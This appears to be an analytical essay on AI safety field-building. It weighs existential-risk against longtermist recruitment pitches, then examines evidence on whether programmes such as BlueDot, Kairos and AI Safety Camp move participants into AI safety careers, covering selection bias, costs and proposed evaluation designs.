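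Most organisers opposed joint socials with EA clubs, but they disagreed about whether to deliberately keep their distance from EA. Some feared that EA would put off students curious about AI safety, or that AI safety would put off students curious about EA, and that EA's reputation would harm their groups. Others thought the two clubs could motivate each other, especially where the same people ran both. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events and otherwise let each community develop separately.

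With so few voters, chance alone could explain some of these margins. If organisers everywhere were evenly divided on a claim, a random dozen of them would still split 9 to 3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time. A split of 9 to 0 would happen only about once in 250 times, so the vote for naming catastrophic risk is harder to attribute to chance. But these organisers were not a random sample, since they had chosen to attend the same workshop and some had already compared experiences. The poll records what a few experienced organisers preferred, and it cannot show whether a selective or openly worried group ends up with better members.

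### Does worrying about AI require longtermism?

CEA's introduction taught longtermism the week before AI. In 2022, several people in EA argued that this made the case for AI safety needlessly hard to accept. One was Neel Nanda, who worked full-time on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but he thought this made almost no difference to what he should do.

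Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, proposed that an introduction should concentrate on the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that a biological catastrophe has at least a 0.1% chance. He thought either claim could justify spending a career on the problem. His ideal fellowship would briefly argue for both, then examine whatever the newcomer doubted.

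Nanda's case for the first claim started with the human brain, which evolution produced despite severe limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head. Engineers do not face those limits, and there is no obvious reason why intelligence should peak with humans. A system might have reasons to compete with people for power, especially if it were better than them at important tasks, could make and carry out plans, and understood what power would let it do. Nanda added that AI research was less than 70 years old, so even if the current approach failed, another might succeed within his lifetime. He did not think the argument was obviously right, but his claim required only a 1% chance, and his own estimate was about 10–20%.

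Two months later, Alexander (2022) made a similar point about publicity in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", so it seemed odd to him to begin by asking people whether they cared equally about their descendants in the year 30,000. People who rejected that idea might stop listening before they heard about the danger to themselves.

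#### A worked example

If a 20-year-old reader accepts that there is a 1% chance of AI killing everyone within her lifetime, that amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today, without counting anyone yet to be born. This helps explain why Nanda thought the moral philosophy could come later.

But she also has to know how much a career could reduce the risk. BlueDot estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety. If their careers together reduced the risk from 1% to 0.99%, they would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or 400 each. That is about six to ten times the 40 to 67 lives that the student in the EA course could save by donating a tenth of her income. But if they reduced the risk only to 0.9999%, each would save four lives in expectation, and she would do more good by donating. Counting future generations could make the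 career the better choice even in that case.

Both reductions are invented, but the chance of catastrophe is the same in each case, so that chance alone can't settle the choice of career. A reader of Nanda's post raised this objection, arguing that an important problem also needs a good plan for reducing it. Many people in AI safety doubted that most of the field's research was helping, and some feared that careless work would make things worse. The reader added that people working on factory farming could reply that their problem was also important and neglected, and thought some of them should continue that work.

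Another reader argued that longtermism still matters to an introduction if it makes AI the most important problem rather than a very important one. Nanda replied that most disagreements in practice were about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is. He thought moral disagreements affected fewer people, and only after they had accepted the factual claims, so he would discuss them later.

Alexander tried to construct a case in which the two views give different answers. In a future world of ten billion people, someone can either rescue a billion people from poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only those ten billion people would have no preference, while a longtermist would prevent the war because extinction would also prevent future generations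 from existing. Alexander thought such close comparisons were rare in reality. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 7,000 living people in expectation, and he reckoned that saving that many through effective charities would cost $30 million. He expected that anyone with $30 million to spend on existential risk could usually reduce it by much more than one in a million.

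### Goals and means

MacAskill, replying to Alexander, wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on. He was not convinced that existential risk was easier to explain. Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated public, who reacted about equally well to both ideas and better to the term "global catastrophic risk" than to "existential risk". AI came last when the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for each of about ten dangers. MacAskill did not think this result meant much, and the tests also took place before ChatGPT.

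His main objection was that people should promote their goals, not just the means that currently serve them. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, people may replace beef with chicken. Even if it improves their health, this could be bad for animals, since it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, someone recruited only through fear of an AI catastrophe might lose interest if AI progress slowed, or ignore the possibility that people control AI successfully and use it to make bad values permanent.

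He also worried that such a person might decide to speed AI up. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years and believes that advanced AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone soon and a 95% chance of doubling the years they have left. Building it gives them 76 years in expectation (95% of 80), so for their own sake they should want it built, even though they accept a risk five times as high as Nanda required. Someone who counts future generations has far more to lose from the 5% chance and might prefer to wait until the technology is safer.

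MacAskill's concern about the quality of the future later became the subject of its own course, the Better Futures Fellowship. The course is based on the claim that if humanity survives but achieves only a small part of what it could, improving that outcome may matter as much as survival. A BlueDot graduate who mainly wants to avoid being killed has little reason to take it. Lili and colleagues evidently saw this, because their optional readings cover the moral ideas that a BlueDot graduate may have missed.

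### Recruiting with existential risk first

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of EA for longtermist reasons, so she had more influence over recruitment than most of the people in this argument. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) recommended that people who prioritised existential risk say so when recruiting others. She thought that if they lost all memory of EA and then learned about the risk, they would probably just try to convince people it was real, rather than invent effective altruism as a way of getting people to work on it.

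This went further than Nanda's proposal. He still wanted an introduction to EA, whereas Zabel hoped to reach people who found EA too philosophical, or who would agree with its ideas but then do something else. She was also uneasy about introducing people to a broad movement while expecting them to adopt one particular priority. The former president of Columbia's EA club made much the same complaint two months later.

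She acknowledged that the field's history was the best evidence against her argument. A surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come through EA, and she knew of relatively few who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though this was less true in 2023 than when she first made the argument in 2022. This history is hard to interpret because hardly anyone had tried recruiting people through existential risk alone. She recommended a medium-sized shift of effort toward that approach for a few years, and wanted EA's own introduction to remain strong.

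One commenter asked what would have happened if EA had made the same decision in the early 2010s. Its organisers might have stopped teaching people to compare problems and instead told them to earn money for effective charities. The movement could then have taken much longer to notice AI. Another commenter, Jelle Donders, argued that people who look for the best way to do good will work on existential risk as long as that seems best, but people who start with existential risk have no similar reason to reconsider. Nanda had already accepted this weakness in his own proposal because he thought the dangers were so large and so few people were working on them.

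Organisations moved towards Zabel's position anyway. In November 2023, Barnes noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that EA organisations were talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks, and that Zabel's team had changed its name accordingly. He was mildly against the change. He thought it might bring in more money and people, but could harm the quality of the community's reasoning and longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes. Nanda had not changed his mind. In the discussion of *We should say more than x risk is high*, he called longtermism "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary". He thought it was obviously sensible to want AI to do what people intend, and that tying this goal to an unusual philosophy put off natural allies.

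### Can fear lead people to useful work?

A course can drop longtermism and still keep impartial concern. The 400 lives in the worked example all belong to people alive today, but the student will find the example persuasive only if she cares about strangers. If she cares only about herself and her family, she may be very worried about AI and still have little reason to choose the most useful job.

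Suppose one job would save 80 lives in expectation, while a better-paid and more interesting job would save eight. Someone who counts everybody alive would take the first. But for someone concerned only with their own survival, the difference between the jobs would be so small that almost any increase in salary would outweigh it. Both jobs might have "AI safety" in the title, so the employee and the people who ran their training course might not notice that anything had gone wrong. A commenter on *The soul of EA is in trouble* similarly complained that for years it had been hard to tell whether people who said "AI safety" meant what effective altruists hoped they meant.

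This is a weakness of recruiting through fear, but people have motives besides fear and philosophy. They may care about their country or take pride in doing a job properly. Zabel pointed out that people with no interest in EA did much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare. An employer who knows which projects are useful can also direct people with ordinary motives towards them.

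People in EA can still be tempted to choose work because it interests them. Nanda wrote that he found it easier to motivate himself through intellectual satisfaction and other people's approval, and that being around effective altruists made AI safety feel "high-status". The same motives might have led him to different work in a group that admired something else.

### Two opening questions

An EA fellow starts by asking which problem to work on, while an AISF participant starts closer to asking how to solve the problem of AI safety. In *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be*, McCurdy (2023) described EA as an investigation of how to do the most good, which many students wanted to do for their own careers but had little help with.

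McCurdy and Robinson both expected a general group to adapt more easily when the evidence changed, and the same may be true of a person. If AI turned out to be much less dangerous, the EA fellow could return to her list, while the AISF participant would have had no practice in choosing another problem. If the danger turned out to be worse, the AISF participant would have the advantage of being able to contribute sooner. AGI Strategy now falls in between, because it offers a choice of several threats.

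The former president of Columbia's effective altruism group wrote in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had settled on AI safety, with two main exceptions: people already committed to animal welfare when they joined, who went into that field, and people with a strong biology background, who went into biosecurity. He also suspected that students became highly engaged mainly because they already thought in similar ways, and that fellows who liked the weeks on charity but rejected the later ones tended to leave.

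In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), Jeyapragasan reported, with low confidence, that the most involved students in the AI groups were asking how they could reduce existential risk as much as possible, rather than which part of the subject was most stimulating. If so, they had come to think much as EAs do without taking the EA course. But the report covers only the most involved students, and the groups' organisers often came from EA.

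The wider group of participants looked less committed. Jones said people on BlueDot's 2024 alignment course often didn't grasp how serious a catastrophe could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot considered most worth working on. In Germany, AIS Collab taught AI safety to students and professionals in 2023 and 2024, and about a quarter said they planned a long-term career in the field.

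None of these observations comes from asking EA fellows and AI safety participants the same questions, so they can't establish how the two groups' motives differ. Asking both groups only at the end of their courses wouldn't separate the courses' effects from differences that were already there. A computer science student who joined an AI club because she liked neural networks would probably answer differently from a student who joined an EA club to fight poverty, even if neither course had changed anyone's mind.

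## Do the courses lead people into AI safety work?

The most detailed evidence comes from the alignment course that began in early 2022. Erwan, who had run it with Bernardi, later published a study of the participants' careers for BlueDot Impact. The organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 places. By BlueDot's count, 18 of those 342 people were working on AI safety when the organisers accepted them, and about two years later, 123 were.

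The course caused the increase only if the additional people would otherwise have done something else. Most of them seem to have been heading towards the field already, judging by Erwan's own figures.

### How BlueDot counted

BlueDot based the starting figure on application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety and career plans. For the later figure, it searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed the alumni in January 2024. It counted people who worked on AI safety roughly full-time.

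Looking everyone up was a good decision, because alumni with a job to report are more likely to answer a survey. But the organisation that ran the course also decided which jobs counted as AI safety. Erwan gave no examples of borderline cases and did not say how many people answered the survey.

BlueDot Impact reports the result as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. A bigger problem is that the 342 include everyone who received an offer, even people who never came. In 2022 the organisers did not know who attended each session, because most facilitators ignored the attendance form. So nobody can check whether people who finished the course were more likely to enter the field than people who left after a week.

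BlueDot divided the gain of 105 people into two groups. The 85 people in the larger group had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot believes the course helped them find useful jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they planned a different one or had no plans. BlueDot compared their applications with their survey answers and what they did next. It concluded that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, though by the end of the same post it claimed this of all 20.

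The 20 are about 6% of those offered places, much less than 36%. The number of people who entered AI safety because of the course could be higher or lower than 20. Some of the 20 had no career plans in January 2022 but might have found AI safety anyway, through the news or a friend, especially as ChatGPT appeared before the year was over. The 85 had only tentative plans, and a few of them might have given up without the course.

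### What did each additional person cost?

BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 per student, or £150,480 for 342 places. The cost per additional person in AI safety depends almost entirely on how many people entered the field because of the course.

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | £1,430 |
| All those with no earlier interest | 20 | £7,520 |
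| Three-quarters of them | 15 | £10,030 |
| Half of them | 10 | £15,050 |

Even the last figure is low compared with a year's salary for one researcher, but it leaves out the participants' time. If each of the 342 people spent 40 hours on the course and their time was worth £20 an hour, they contributed another £273,600, nearly twice what the organisers spent. The cost per redirected person would then be about £21,200, even if all 20 counted. Many participants presumably enjoyed the course or learned something useful from it, so not all of this time was a loss.

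The table also leaves out any benefit from helping the 85 enter the field sooner. If the course brought each of them in three months earlier, it added about 21 years of work, at a cost of around £7,100 per extra year. If it saved them only one month each, the cost would be about £21,200 per extra year. BlueDot did not estimate the time saved, so these figures show only what the course would have achieved if it did speed people up by that much.

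Whichever figure is right for 2022, it may not apply to BlueDot's current courses. Erwan expected them to do more good than the earlier course because they had trained facilitators, more demanding exercises and automated administration, and because there were more jobs for graduates. But more jobs would also help people who had never taken the course.

### Later claims

BlueDot has not published a similar study of a later round. Its shorter claims, and one by Kairos, are hard to compare because each uses a different definition of success.

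| Source | Claim | What counts | Out of how many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, job advertisement with plans for 2025 | Around 1,000 graduates | "High-impact jobs", undefined | About 5,000 trained |
| BlueDot Impact, undated profile on a job board | "Hundreds" of graduates | Work at Anthropic, DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute | More than 7,000 trained |
| BlueDot Impact, home page in 2026 | 25% of graduates | "Impactful roles" within six months, undefined | Not given |
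| Kairos, September 2026 | Around 80 people | Full-time roles at core AI safety organisations | Not given |

The 25% cannot mean that a quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 graduates now work full-time on AI safety. That would be 2,500 people, and BlueDot has estimated that the whole field has about 2,000 full-time workers. Perhaps the percentage covers only recent graduates, or "impactful roles" include jobs in biosecurity and general policy. It is also unclear whether someone living on a BlueDot career transition grant, which can be $20,000 to $200,000, would count as having a role.

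Kairos counted more carefully. Its staff had an AI agent search for everyone in its historical records, then checked by hand that each person it found had a full-time job at an organisation they considered committed to AI safety or policy. They called their count of 80 people a conservative estimate. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 beginners in its latest round, so 80 is probably a modest share of all participants. But many participants joined too recently to have found a job.

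Kairos also believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their jobs mainly to its programmes. It cites surveys taken before and after each programme, and people who had no contact with any other AI safety programme. Another course can't have led those people to their jobs, but a determined person might have found one without taking any course.

### Selection bias

People who take AI safety courses may differ from those who don't in ways that affect what they do next. This selection bias arises first because people already interested in the subject apply, and again because organisers choose the applicants who seem most likely to act on that interest. BlueDot now tells applicants to AGI Strategy that it wants people who will act within six months, and it advertises how many graduates have roles within six months. If its staff choose well, that number will be high even if participants learn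 nothing.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of whom will find work in AI safety whether or not they take the course. The organisers judge applicants well, so the 400 people they admit include 160 of these 200. Even if the course has no effect, 40% of participants will work in AI safety, compared with fewer than 7% of rejected applicants.

There are ways to find out which of a participant's later steps a course caused, but it seems that no AI safety course has used them. Bernardi, who had noticed that people apply because they are already interested, was too pessimistic in concluding in 2024 that organisers can never know.

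*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, September 2026) reports an audit of 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety. Thomas-Walters was an evaluation specialist who was new to the field and had no stake in any of the programmes. They included BlueDot, SPAR and Pathfinder, as well as longer research placements such as MATS, which pairs beginners with established researchers. None of the 17 had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measure of success before a round began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

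Thomas-Walters criticised BlueDot for not defining the 25% on its home page. The 2022 study is better than the home page because it gives a denominator and explains how BlueDot looked people up, but it also has no comparison group. She was less fair to Kairos when she wrote that its retrospective "looked at" around 80 people. Kairos had searched the records of all its programmes, and those 80 were the successes it found.

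#### Did the job need that person?

Thomas-Walters also pointed out that a graduate's new job adds to the field only if the graduate would not have found such a job anyway and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. BlueDot's study deals only with the first condition. If a graduate gets a research post over an equally qualified applicant, the course has changed who holds the job, but the amount of AI safety research stays about the same.

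The second condition is probably harder for junior researchers to meet than it was in 2022. Thomas-Walters cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research programmes in 2026. Kairos now thinks generalists, who can run projects and organisations, are scarcer in the field than researchers. A course that persuaded an experienced manager to move into AI safety might therefore add more than one that produced another applicant for a research job. A graduate who starts an organisation may also create jobs for others. To find out how much a graduate adds, somebody would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, and none of the 17 programmes had published this evidence.

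### How programme staff replied

Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and does not claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. BlueDot says something similar about its 85. The aim is reasonable, especially if advanced AI may arrive within a few years, but showing that a programme achieves it would require measuring how long similar people took to find work without the programme.

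Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail but never published its findings. He expected it had done the same for other large grants, and he doubted that outside evaluators would necessarily do better, because judging AI safety research takes specialised knowledge. Another reader objected that funders try to choose the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme changed. Unpublished findings also cannot help applicants decide whether to spend 25 hours on a course, or help other organisers learn which parts were useful.

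Several people discussed choosing participants by lottery. Kidd thought this would be a mistake for MATS, because its mentors are volunteers who want to pick the best people, and a weaker group would waste their time when there might be little time left. This argument is much weaker for an introductory course. BlueDot's facilitators do not choose their participants, and BlueDot already turns away more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy.

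A more confident reader thought the programmes plainly worked and that the money would be better spent on improving them. But organisers who judge a programme by its participants' satisfaction can be wrong about whether it works. NextBillion, a website about business and development, described a programme that advised farmers. More of the surveyed farmers were enthusiastic than critical, but a randomised trial found that the programme had failed in its main aim of increasing their knowledge of good farming practices. The farmers liked the service and could not easily tell how much they would have known without it. Similarly, AI safety graduates who credit a course with their new careers cannot easily tell whether they would have made the change without it.

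The exchange led ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good also said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

### Three fairer comparisons

#### Applicants near the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Organisers score applications and admit everyone above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, a person with 71 points is probably much like a person with 69. The course is therefore the likely reason if people just above the cut-off do markedly better afterwards. She suggested checking who worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. The programmes already have the scores, and much of the information about later jobs is public. Past applicants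 did not submit their details for research, so the organisers would need their consent or another legal basis.

This could be done without changing any admission decisions. Its main weakness is that it measures the effect only on borderline applicants. A member of ML4Good's staff said that its camps were run mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieved more than the other 12 combined, and that the design would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to get into the field without help. They may both be right, since a course could make an outstanding person more productive even if it made little difference to whether she entered AI safety.

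#### A lottery

Random selection would deal with the problem more completely. If BlueDot had more suitable applicants than places, it could fill some places by lottery and later compare the applicants who won places with those who didn't. *Measuring Impact* (2025), from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, explains that randomisation makes the two groups comparable at the outset. The group without the programme then shows roughly what would have happened to the participants without it. On average, the groups would be alike even in things nobody recorded, such as determination or having a well-connected friend.

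The study would have to be fairly large. If the 2022 course made a difference only to the 20 people BlueDot says it redirected, then without it 103 of the 342 people (30%) would still have been working in AI safety, compared with the actual 36%. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on such a difference would be about nine percentage points, so a real gain of six points could easily go undetected. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need about 960 people in each group. BlueDot might reach that number by combining several rounds, but MATS, which has 60 to 100 people per round, could not do so alone.

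#### A waiting list

A waiting list is gentler, because everyone eventually gets a place. Half of the suitable applicants would start now and the other half in a year, and BlueDot would compare the two groups just before the second began. This would directly test whether the course gets people into jobs sooner, but not whether it changes where they end up, because by then both groups would have taken it. The comparison would overstate the course's effect if some people on the list put off looking for a job until after the course, and understate it if some took a different course while they waited.

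### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

The closest thing to an independent study is Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned and published in full. Newcomers at the camp join a research project for several weeks. Arb looked up 101 participants from three online rounds and found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had published something afterwards, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

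They concluded that the camp probably turned 5–10% of its participants into AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. BlueDot's 20 people were 6% of those offered places, which is within the same 5–10% range. The similarity is a little reassuring, but neither study had a comparison group, and they measured success differently, one by jobs and the other by publications.

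The camp's survey results also depend heavily on who replied. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share of all 249 participants would be 1.6%. BlueDot's claims about its 85 accelerated alumni rest partly on similar survey answers.

### What is known about EA fellowships?

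The evidence on EA fellowships mostly concerns who stayed involved in a student group, not who went on to a career in AI safety. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside checked whether the Yale group's interview scores had predicted which fellows later became most engaged. They ranked the fellows in each round by engagement, from dropouts at the bottom, through facilitators and board members, to presidents of the group at the top. They then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the interview scores, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated.

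| Yale round | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The interview scores appear to have been useless, but the intervals are so wide that a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Readers also pointed out that the group had followed only the people it admitted. One compared this to professional basketball, where height barely predicts which players earn the most, although a team that stopped choosing tall players would do worse. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed in the spring rounds, so the data included some low scorers. They decided that choosing fellows by interview score had not been worth the effort. They planned to keep the interviews, partly to discourage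 people who could not commit the time, but to admit everyone above a basic standard as far as places allowed.

If applicants' scores predict later behaviour as poorly elsewhere as they did at Yale, rejected applicants closely resemble accepted ones and make a good comparison group for evaluating a course. However, Yale's organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved in the group, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. This may mean that the fellowship draws people in, or that people avoid a club that has turned them down. In the second case, the comparison would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

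The EA group at the London School of Economics compared the applicants it accepted to its first fellowship with the roughly 60% it rejected. Those accepted had a 35% greater chance of engaging with the group in other ways, such as coming to a social or joining the committee. The difference disappeared once the organisers took account of application and interview scores, so the group had apparently chosen people who would have engaged anyway. The study was small and covered only the term of the fellowship, so it could not detect changes in career plans a year later.

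There is no equivalent of BlueDot's 2022 study for the fellowship's effect on careers. According to McCurdy and Woodside, many of the Yale group's most engaged members had gone on to careers that effective altruists consider high-impact, and credited their continuing involvement with the group. They gave no number and had not yet surveyed fellows about what they did longer term. Zabel observed that a surprisingly large share of people doing valuable work on existential risk came through EA, but that includes the whole movement, with its books, conferences and friendships. It is therefore impossible to say whether 100 places on an EA fellowship would send more people into AI safety than 100 places on an AI safety course.

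### Alumni who build more capable AI

All these counts rest on the assumption that a new recruit is a gain. The researchers who assessed AI Safety Camp said they assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp did no harm to its participants or the field. They also admitted that it is often unclear whether a piece of work contributes more to safety or to making AI more powerful. Kidd similarly mentioned that people in AI safety seriously disagree about whether training models with human feedback, a standard topic in the courses, has helped or hurt.

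A graduate might also go straight into building more powerful systems. Early critics of AISF feared this, and people in the 2023 debate over student groups knew of individual cases, but nobody seems to have published a count. BlueDot names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as employers of its alumni. Both have safety teams but also develop some of the most capable models, so the "hundreds" of alumni at such places could include many whose work has little to do with safety.

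BlueDot could probably have produced a rough figure for how many people from 2022 went on to work on making AI more capable. It looked up everyone who had received an offer, and 219 of them were not working full-time on AI safety two years later. Some were presumably still students, and others had ordinary software jobs, but Erwan did not say how many were working on making AI more capable. Interpreting that number would also require a comparison group, because BlueDot's applicants included many programmers and machine-learning students, and AI companies would have hired some of them without the course.
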